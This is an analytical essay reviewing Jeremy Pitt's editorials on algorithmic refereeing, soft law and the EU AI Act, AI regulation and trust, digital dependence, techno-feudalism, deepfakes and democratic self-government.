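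The third objection is the strongest. British ministers had claimed to be "following the science" during the pandemic, which Pitt called misleading because scientists advise and politicians decide. He feared that politicians would find it even easier to defend harmful decisions by saying they were "following the algorithm". Boris Johnson had already blamed an algorithm for the 2020 exam grades. Under a law that defines the computer's answer as correct, ministers could go further and deny that anything had gone wrong.

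### SmartFlag and the correction of bias

Pitt had already helped to design a system of this kind. *From Classification to Definition* (Singh, Bodhe et al., 2019) describes SmartFlag, which would track the ball and players with sensors and use machine learning to decide whether an offside position was an offence. Pitt was the last of the paper's five authors, and the other four, Rahul Singh, Ankur Ravindra Bodhe, Pranav Kanuparthi and Aditya Ananthakrishnan, had been at RV College of Engineering in Bengaluru, India.

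The authors called the idea "algorithmic definition". Normally, lawmakers write a rule and a referee decides whether an event fits it. Under algorithmic definition, a player is offside because the program outputs that he is. The authors expected this to make decisions consistent from match to match, spare referees some abuse and make match-fixing harder. They accepted that only field trials and surveys could fully confirm the benefits.

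They also argued that a machine's bias may be easier to correct than a referee's. Human bias varies with the crowd and other outside pressures, while a program's bias comes mainly from its designers and stays constant. This is plausible for a system that helps a referee apply a rule. If the system penalised fast attackers too often, engineers could run it on thousands of old clips, measure the error and adjust the system.

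But they could only measure the error by comparing the program's answers with correct ones from another source. If an algorithm defines the offence, that comparison is impossible, because whatever the program outputs is correct. The argument about bias therefore supports using machines to assist referees, but not letting them define the offence. Consistency also has a drawback, because an undetected bias would affect every match.

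In the end the authors were ambivalent. More data can reduce doubt about what happened, but it helps less with ambiguity about what a lawmaker or a player intended. For example, a British driver who enters a bus lane to let an emergency vehicle pass is still liable for a fine. A human official might forgive the driver, but an automated system that followed the letter of the law might not. The authors worried that people who got used to algorithmic definition in sport would accept it in the courts or in autonomous weapons, where a valid target would be defined as whatever the missile hit. They also saw a practical danger that if SmartFlag broke down after years of use, there might be nobody left who could apply the offside rule.

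Singh and colleagues concluded by advising administrators to consider a rule's purpose before automating it. The offside rule was meant to stop players from crowding around each goal, and being offside by a toenail has little to do with that.

According to Ingenia's *Football by numbers*, leagues including the Premier League have since started using AI to find the moment of the kick and the offside line, and a video referee checks both. Officials still have to judge whether a player in an offside position interfered with play.

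### The case for soft law

Pitt's editorial appeared in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Soft law consists of codes, standards and guidelines that create expectations but that governments do not directly enforce, unlike hard law, which consists of statutes and regulations. Pitt stretched the term "soft law" to include the laws of football, while the other contributors applied it to AI.

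The guest editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), selected the articles from an Arizona State University project that held two workshops in 2020. They argued that when a technology first reaches the market, companies are better off with some guidance than none, and that standards bodies or industry groups can often provide it before legislators act. The Charles Koch Foundation funded the project, and two contributors from the Charles Koch Institute proposed hard law for governments' use of facial recognition and soft law for companies' use. Readers may ask whether the funding favoured lighter rules for business, although the guest editors also wrote that soft law was not the answer to every problem.

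The guest editors held that soft law depends on trust and credibility because nobody has to obey it. Hilary Sutcliffe and Samantha Brown linked trust to seven qualities, including competence, fairness and a focus on the public interest. Craig Shank, formerly of Microsoft, wrote that a credible programme needs the right participants, a process that withstands scrutiny and a useful result.

Other contributors looked for incentives. Insurers could require a company to follow certain standards before covering it, and the American Bar Association could set norms for lawyers that would lead their suppliers to improve AI tools. Soft law can also lead to hard law. For example, several US federal agencies had based binding requirements on a voluntary cybersecurity framework.

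Gutierrez's own research suggests that the incentives matter more than the statements of principle. He and a colleague compiled 634 soft law programmes for AI and checked them against more than 100 criteria. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. A company could endorse such a programme and ignore it, and the public would have no reliable way to find out.

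### The forecast and the EU AI Act

In *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions*, published in the same issue, Johnson and Bowman (2021) expected softer norms to play a leading part in the global governance of AI over the next five to ten years. They expected most of this governance to come from standards bodies and partnerships between governments, companies and civil society. Treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join them. With nanotechnology, calls for an international agreement had produced little hard law, while voluntary standards had influenced national policy. Johnson and Bowman also warned that some standards bodies charge participation fees, which can exclude people who cannot pay.

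They made an exception for the European Union, which had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. They thought this move towards hard law would remain unique to Europe in the shorter term.

The EU published the final Act in July 2024. It bans some uses of AI and requires measures such as risk management, data governance and human oversight for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

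The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, with a second high-risk deadline in August 2028. The duties stayed the same. The rules that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the EU's AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models the same day.

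According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes to the Act simplified obligations for smaller organisations but widened restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and wrote that the EU had only gained time.

Five years on, the forecast looks partly right. Johnson and Bowman correctly treated the EU as an exception, and standards are important even there. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. But hard law is no longer unique to Europe. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Johnson and Bowman also thought a European framework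 convention on AI was unlikely, but the Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024.

### Why regulation alone may fail

Pitt returned to regulation in the December 2023 issue as a co-author of Powers, Linnyk and colleagues' *The stuff we swim in*. The article, whose twelve authors also included Lewis and Marsh, argued that even binding rules could not by themselves give people good reason to trust AI.

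They described the usual view of regulation as a triangle of regulators, developers and AI systems, in which regulators make rules and certify products, and users trust a product because they trust the organisations behind it. They conceded that this approach works where conditions change slowly. In many countries, for example, compulsory vehicle inspections correlate with the number of road accidents.

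Because AI changes quickly, the authors expected a "law lag" while governments drafted, approved and enforced new rules. They cited the CumEx scandal, in which traders claimed back the same dividend tax more than once and regulators found the loopholes only after traders had begun to exploit them. Late rules may also go too far and block useful products, which favours large companies with the resources to stay ahead. Regulators also have their own aims, and Pitt argued elsewhere that industry influence weakens them.

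The history of the AI Act supports the point about delay. The new deadline for standalone high-risk systems falls more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating. But legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the Act, so a slow process can still respond to new technology.

Powers and colleagues wanted to also consider the surroundings in which people decide whether to trust a system. They divided these into five "fields": culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology. The paper's title refers to a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace about fish that do not notice the water around them.

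The paper borrowed a model from physics to describe how the fields work. Particles collide often, while a background field may change so slowly that physicists can treat it as constant. Similarly, a researcher can usually treat a social norm as fixed while studying individual decisions. The paper argued that AI now changes technology too fast for this approach. It wrote the technology field as φ = φ̄ + η, where φ̄ is its constant average and η is the fluctuation around it. The model represents the fluctuation as an additional agent that interacts with people, so AI appears both as part of the background and as something people deal with directly, as they do with a chatbot.

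As technology gains influence, the other four fields lose some of theirs, and rules that depend on shared knowledge or strong public institutions become less effective. This is a useful picture, but the article makes recommendations that do not depend on the physics, tests no predictions, and does not explain how to measure culture or power in the equations.

The authors mainly recommended educating adults as well as children about the uses and ethics of AI. They compared this to road safety, which everyone, including people who never drove, had to learn once cars were common. Informed citizens could form coalitions and influence how the technology develops. The authors also wanted universities and the media to be more independent, and hoped that AI could support public consultations and citizens' assemblies. They asked when people should be able to demand a decision from a human. They acknowledged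 that education might mostly help those who already had more schooling and money.

### The reply from supporters of binding rules or a pause

Powers and colleagues dismissed calls by senior researchers to halt AI development as "pusillanimous and self-exculpating". The best-known call was an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The criticism is about the researchers' motives, not whether a halt would work.

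Supporters of a pause could use the article's argument against it. If the law is always late because technology moves too fast, slowing the technology would give legislators time to catch up. It would also give time for education, which takes years when it begins with young children. The practical objection is that rival companies and countries would have to stop too. That would probably require an international agreement, and Johnson and Bowman's account of treaties suggests that it would come slowly and would not bind states that stayed out.

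The case for binding rules is stronger. Few supporters of regulation think it is enough alone, so they can accept the article's main claim and still ask what else would restrain a company that prefers profit to safety. The article states that "we cannot therefore rely on AI system creators" to act ethically, which is a good reason to have enforceable rules. Education does not give people the power to refuse a technology. A call-centre worker may understand exactly how a webcam system works and still have to accept it to keep the job.

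The Albanian ruling against Teleperformance shows that an enforceable rule can protect workers whether or not they understand the software. The case began with a union, the kind of coalition that Powers and colleagues hoped informed citizens would form.

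## Surveillance, dependence and democracy

Most people choose to buy their phones and fitness trackers, unlike workplace webcams. Over several editorials, Pitt tried to explain how such choices could damage democracy. He argued that the devices collect data, platform owners use it to make people dependent, and weak governments let the owners set the terms.

### Data and persuasion

Pitt began this account in *Being Human in the Days/Daze of Big Data* (2019), prompted by a Cambridge student debate on whether big data destroys what it means to be human. He answered that data cannot do this alone, but someone who abuses it might. Manufacturers had built sensors for almost everything the body does, and people carried them willingly. Once a company has enough data about a large group, it needs only a few facts about one person to predict that person's preferences or political affiliation.

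Pitt used Aristotle's account of rhetoric to explain the political harm. A speaker persuades through reasoned argument, a credible character and appeals to emotion, so citizens need to be able to test all three. Pitt thought they were losing this ability because they were handing critical thinking over to digital assistants and treating search rankings and follower counts as signs of expertise. Platforms also knew which emotional appeals had worked on each person, and a small shift in opinion could change the result of a close referendum.

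Pitt showed that platform owners had the means and a motive to manipulate people, but he did not measure how many votes any targeted message changed. Some of the causes he listed, such as rote learning and excessive testing in schools, have little to do with big data.

### How a user becomes a revenue stream

In *From Trust and Loyalty to Lock-In and Digital Dependence* (2020), Pitt described how online businesses stopped trying to earn loyalty. Around the turn of the millennium, they saw two opportunities, customer lock-in and marketing to a "segment of one". A locked-in customer depends on a vendor and cannot switch to another without substantial cost. Pitt's example was Microsoft, which entangled its browser's code with the Windows operating system. In marketing to a segment of one, a company tracks a person's behaviour, links it to financial and demographic data, and makes an offer to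 that individual instead of to a broad group of customers. People give away the details piecemeal and may not realise that a company has combined them.

Together, these practices turn each user into a separate revenue stream. A platform can take commission on sales, sell one product cheaply to increase sales of another, and earn a tiny sum from each of billions of advertisements. It has less need for trust and loyalty, which customers can withdraw.

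Pitt argued that companies then added psychology, much of it from gambling, and created digital dependence. One technique is the near miss, which according to Pitt triggers enough dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, to encourage another try. British law fixed the share of stakes that betting terminals had to return as winnings, but not how often players nearly won. Suppose a machine has three independent reels, each with a 20% chance of showing a cherry, and pays out only for three cherries. A player will win on 0.8% of spins and see exactly two cherries on 9.6%. A designer could keep the wins at 0.8% but make two cherries appear on 30% of spins. The player would lose just as much money but seem to come close about three times as often.

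Video games use similar techniques to sell loot boxes, which cost real money and contain a random selection of items or characters. A game may offer items that make progress easier only in loot boxes, and make the best items scarce. A few rich players, known as "whales", spend heavily on rare items and drive up prices for everyone else. Pitt saw the same methods in social media. Pulling down a screen to refresh it resembles pulling the arm of a slot machine, because the reward comes only some of the time.

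He acknowledged that doctors were unsure whether heavy use of such products was clinically an addiction. He listed symptoms of dependence, such as needing to use a product more for the same effect and neglecting work or family, but did not estimate how many users had them. In the short term, he wanted regulation of political advertising, psychological manipulation and wilful misinformation. In the longer term, he suggested assessing the harm to users and communities, and whether a company had meant to create a mild habit or an addiction.

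### Toxic relationships with devices

Pitt extended the argument in *Toxic Technology* (2023), borrowing the idea of a toxic relationship from counselling. Such a relationship does more harm than good, and the person it harms finds it difficult or impossible to leave. Pitt found the difficulty of leaving more disturbing than the harm. For example, many employers and banks now check a person's identity through a phone, so someone who loses it may be unable to work or pay for things. The owner may insure the phone, but the insurer may require them to switch on a tracking feature, so they give up data as well as money.

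Several cognitive biases also make it hard to leave. Loss aversion means people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so someone who has spent years collecting followers may keep an app that makes them anxious. The endowment effect leads people to overvalue what they already own, such as a phone that holds their photographs and messages. People who waste an evening or lose a week's wages at an online casino tend to blame themselves instead of the company. Pitt also listed a preference for the status quo, resistance to unwelcome evidence, and the belief that everyone else is in the same position.

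These biases explain why people might stay in a harmful relationship, but they would also keep people in a good one. Most people would find it hard to give up a bank account, for example, and that does not make banking toxic. The charge therefore depends on whether devices do more harm than good. Pitt admitted that quantifying this was "extremely problematic", but he concluded that the harm had come to outweigh the good, for individuals and for society. His case is strongest for online casinos, which profit directly from their customers' losses, and much weaker for phones in general.

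### The iron triangle

In *The BigTech-Academia-Parliamentary Complex and Techno-Feudalism* (2020), Pitt offered an explanation for governments' failure to restrain the companies whose products are said to do so much harm. He started from the iron triangle in American defence, in which interest groups help legislators win elections, legislators approve money for the executive, and the interest groups receive contracts and light regulation. The groups spend some of the proceeds on more lobbying.

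In Pitt's version, universities supply graduates to technology firms, the firms lobby politicians, and the politicians fund universities. In the other direction, firms fund academics, academics advise politicians, and politicians use the advice when they regulate the firms. Pitt accepted that this could be constructive, but he thought each exchange had gone wrong.

His evidence varies considerably in strength. On graduates, he wrote that some courses sidelined professional ethics, and offered only an impression that it "sometimes feels" as if firms want staff who can run the machinery without asking difficult questions. On lobbying, he gave the example of Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister until 2015, whom Facebook hired in 2018 to run its global affairs and communications. Pitt did not show that Facebook had received any favour in return. He also cited Cambridge Analytica's interference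 in the Brexit referendum as a case of platforms letting others use them to distort politics.

He described real features of the British public funding system. Doctoral programmes had rigid four-year timetables, and researchers had to quantify the impact of their work, especially on the economy. He argued that this discouraged long-term research. Deep learning, for example, grew out of 1980s work on neural networks, but it took 30 to 40 years for enough data and computing power to become available. An impact test might well have rejected that work, but this does not show that politicians designed the test to suit technology firms.

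Pitt gave the least support for his most serious charge, that firms could choose to fund sympathetic academics, who would then give governments biased advice. He wrote that "There is no suggestion that this happens", then remarked that he was "conveniently overlooking the phenomenon of funding bias". He ironically hinted at an accusation but named no firm, academic or piece of advice, so he identified a risk without documenting that it had occurred.

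Pitt's last complaint was about tax. He argued that if an 18-year-old spent the next four years on a sofa, no technology firm would offer her a six-figure salary, but one might if she spent them at university. He concluded that she and the university had created the value, while she paid most of the cost through a student loan and the employer was a main beneficiary. He proposed an effective corporation tax and a progressive graduate tax, which people with rich parents could not avoid by paying off a loan. He conceded that the comparison was a claim because the experiment would be hard to run. The experiment also would not show whether the employer was paying for what she had learned or for a certificate of abilities she already had. The case for the corporation tax is sound either way, because the firm benefits from a university system that it did not build.

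### Techno-feudalism and its critics

Pitt called the result of weak regulation and taxation "techno-feudalism". Medieval monarchs granted land to aristocrats in exchange for military service, and peasants on the land gave up their labour for notional protection. In his analogy, an elected government lets a company dominate an activity such as search or transport in exchange for political support, money and jobs for former politicians. Users are the "info-peasantry", who supply data in return for a service and cannot negotiate the terms.

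The technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked similar comparisons by other writers in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). His main objection also applies to Pitt, whom he did not discuss. In the Marxist account Morozov started from, feudal lords take what peasants produce by force or the threat of it, while capitalists hire workers and invest to beat their competitors. Technology firms behave like capitalists. Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its annual research spending from $16.6 billion to $27.5 billion between 2017 and 2020, which a landlord living on rent would have no reason to do. Google also makes a product, search results, which it gives away so that it can sell advertisers access to its users. Morozov added that Google gains a great deal by indexing other people's pages without paying for them, an advantage that Pitt misses by focusing on users' data.

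Morozov also complained that talk of feudalism hides how much the American state helped its technology industry. This criticism applies less to Pitt, because in his version governments grant companies their power. But Morozov also remarked that the left and the right now share the same description, and that does apply to Pitt. In *Toxic Technology*, Pitt cited Joel Kotkin's *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, one of Morozov's examples from the right.

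Cédric Durand, a French economist whose book Morozov had criticised, replied in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022). He conceded that the likeness to medieval society was "distant and incomplete", since modern production, unlike small-scale feudal production, depends on cooperation among huge numbers of people. He based the comparison on how platforms get their income. People and businesses need access to privately owned systems to coordinate their activities, so a platform's revenue is more like a road toll than the price of a product. On this view, heavy investment fits the feudal comparison because the firms invest to gain control.

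The toll describes lock-in well, but private toll roads also exist under capitalism, and a monopoly can overcharge people who have no alternative without being feudal.

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Morozov pointed to fierce price competition in AI and the $320 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in AI infrastructure that year. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), Durand replied that feudal lords had also spent heavily to outdo each other, on fortifications and wars. He argued that platforms drain other businesses, citing weak private investment and productivity growth in rich economies while the technology sector boomed. This is doubtful, since he himself dated the productivity slowdown to the mid-1990s, before Google existed, and accepted that inequality, finance and government policy also contributed.

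Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes the technology billionaires who stood near Donald Trump at his inauguration. Some observers thought the billionaires had captured the state, while others thought they were deferring to it. Pitt's iron triangle is compatible with both readings, because an exchange of favours does not show which side is in charge.

Most of Pitt's case holds without the analogy, though he would lose the suggestion that a new social order has arrived. Lock-in, one-sided terms, lobbying and tax avoidance are familiar under capitalism, and governments already know how to regulate and tax companies. Pitt wrote in *Toxic Technology* that firms compete for attention partly because "late capitalism" obliges them to maximise profit. He also complained that private space companies could afford ambitious research because they paid too little tax, and such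 companies look more like the investors Morozov describes than idle landlords. Nathan Schneider makes a narrower comparison in *Governable Spaces*, where "implicit feudalism" means the habit of giving administrators nearly total power over online communities. That usage would suit Pitt's interest in self-government and requires no theory of the economy.

### Deepfakes and satire

Pitt also worried that citizens were losing ways to hold powerful people to account, including ridicule. In *Deepfake Videos and DDoS Attacks* (2019), he told a story from a Japanese internment camp in China in 1943. The most domineering men competed to chair the committee for "General Affairs", thinking it would run the camp. "General" was a mistranslation of "Miscellaneous". The other prisoners laughed at the winner, who resigned and never regained his influence.

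Deepfakes threaten this kind of check. Their makers train two neural networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to detect them, until the detector can no longer tell fake from real. Pitt feared that a fake released just before an election could change the result before anyone exposed it, or that a party could make a fake and blame its opponents. He also saw that if fakes look real, politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake. *Deep Fakes*, an article in the California Law Review, calls this advantage the "liar's dividend".

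The danger to satire is that a politician announces an absurd policy, drops it and then denies having announced it. Pitt called this the "deliberate denial of satire", a pun on the denial-of-service attacks that overwhelm websites. But he thought shameless politicians had already weakened satire by saying things more outlandish than any sketch, so deepfakes are at most a further cause. He considered education, detection software and law partial remedies, and wanted politicians to renounce deepfakes and voters to reject those who would not. His appeal is unlikely to persuade the shameless politicians he had in mind, so discouraging deepfakes would depend mostly on voters.

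### Government in bad faith

Pitt's sharpest attack on a government was *Governing in Bad Faith* (2021), which opened an issue on AI and equity but had little to do with AI. In September 2020, the British government published guidance on teaching about relationships, sex and health. It told schools not to use any material, even if harmless, from organisations that took "extreme political stances", such as wanting to abolish democracy or capitalism. Pitt thought the guidance would exclude a leaflet on citizens' assemblies from the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

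He then applied the guidance to the government that wrote it. Schools were to avoid groups that taught people to disregard the law, but the prime minister had unlawfully suspended Parliament and stayed in office. Pitt concluded that the guidance barred teachers from using government material, including the guidance itself. He argued that the greater danger to democracy came from leaders who undermined it from within.

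The charge of hypocrisy is effective, and Pitt was right that "capitalism" is too vague for such a rule. He went too far when he asked how teachers could discuss Marx. The passages he quoted restricted whose materials schools could use but did not ban the subject, although a cautious teacher might avoid both.

### Consent that people can withdraw

A year later, in *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism* (2022), Pitt set out what a working democracy needs. He drew heavily on the political theorist Josiah Ober and named five preconditions:

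- Civic dignity: citizens count as equals who are worth hearing, and nobody humiliates or tricks them.
- Confluent values: citizens share values that stand or fall together, such as security, prosperity and the avoidance of tyranny.
- Epistemic diversity: different people know different things, so no central authority knows enough to decide everything.
- Accessible education: each generation learns how to govern itself and why it should share the work.
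- Legitimate consent: people understand what they agree to, have a real say and can change their minds.

Clicking "I agree" is poor consent by the last of these standards if leaving a platform means losing one's contacts and photographs. Lock-in is then a political problem as well as a commercial one. Pitt wrote that all five preconditions were under considerable threat, but he did not say how far each could weaken before democracy failed. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to examine than for judging whether a democracy has failed.

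The political philosophy in the title is milder than it sounds. Pitt used "anarchy" to mean no ruler and no unjustifiable rules. Under his socialism, the public would control only the property that a community needs to function. For example, a trust could run software for organising meetings or charitable donations as a public service, without advertising or data collection.

In *Toxic Technology*, Pitt contrasted democracy with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain. Democratic procedure is slow on purpose, so that people can deliberate, make exceptions and reverse mistakes. Pitt described smart contracts as impulsive, fixed and irrevocable. If a council agrees to pay a builder in stages and then discovers fraud, councillors can vote to stop the next payment. A smart contract will send it unless the programmers chose to include a way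 to stop it. Irrevocability can be useful, for instance to prevent a corrupt official from diverting the money.

### Contributive justice

Pitt made his positive proposal in *Contributive Justice and Self-Actualizing Systems*, published in the December 2022 issue. He began by criticizing meritocracy, which is supposed to reward talent and effort. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, he argued that it makes winners arrogant and losers resentful, and he cited research showing that rewards in academic science went to those who most confidently asserted their own productivity. He added that online ratings of drivers, doctors and professors worsened these problems by reducing a relationship to a public score.

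Contributive justice requires that everyone have an opportunity to contribute meaningfully to decisions and useful work, whereas distributive justice is about who gets what. Pitt divided contributive justice into civic education, which explains why people should take part; civic participation, which involves them; and civic dignity, which makes taking part worthwhile.

He wanted digital communities to own their platforms, control their data and design their institutions with the people who use them, much as in public interest technology. He thought members should be able to see what they contribute, but the platform should not turn their values into scores. He saw strong potential for blockchain-style systems here, provided they avoided wasting energy and creating bad incentives. Three months later he criticised smart contracts for being irrevocable, so a community that took his advice would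 need to build in a way to reverse decisions.

Pitt's account of dignity has a more serious problem. He proposed that users have dignity if they consider themselves dignified, but he also held that deceiving citizens damages their dignity. People who do not know they have been deceived may still feel dignified. A platform would therefore need an outside check, such as an independent auditor, to catch the manipulation that Pitt had warned about since 2019.

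He kept working on self-government after his editorship, including with Asimina Mertzani and Ober in *Self-governing systems* (2025). The 2022 proposal left open how a community platform would attract members from the large commercial ones. Pitt's account of lock-in suggests most people would stay where their contacts are, unless the law required companies to let users take their contacts and data with them.
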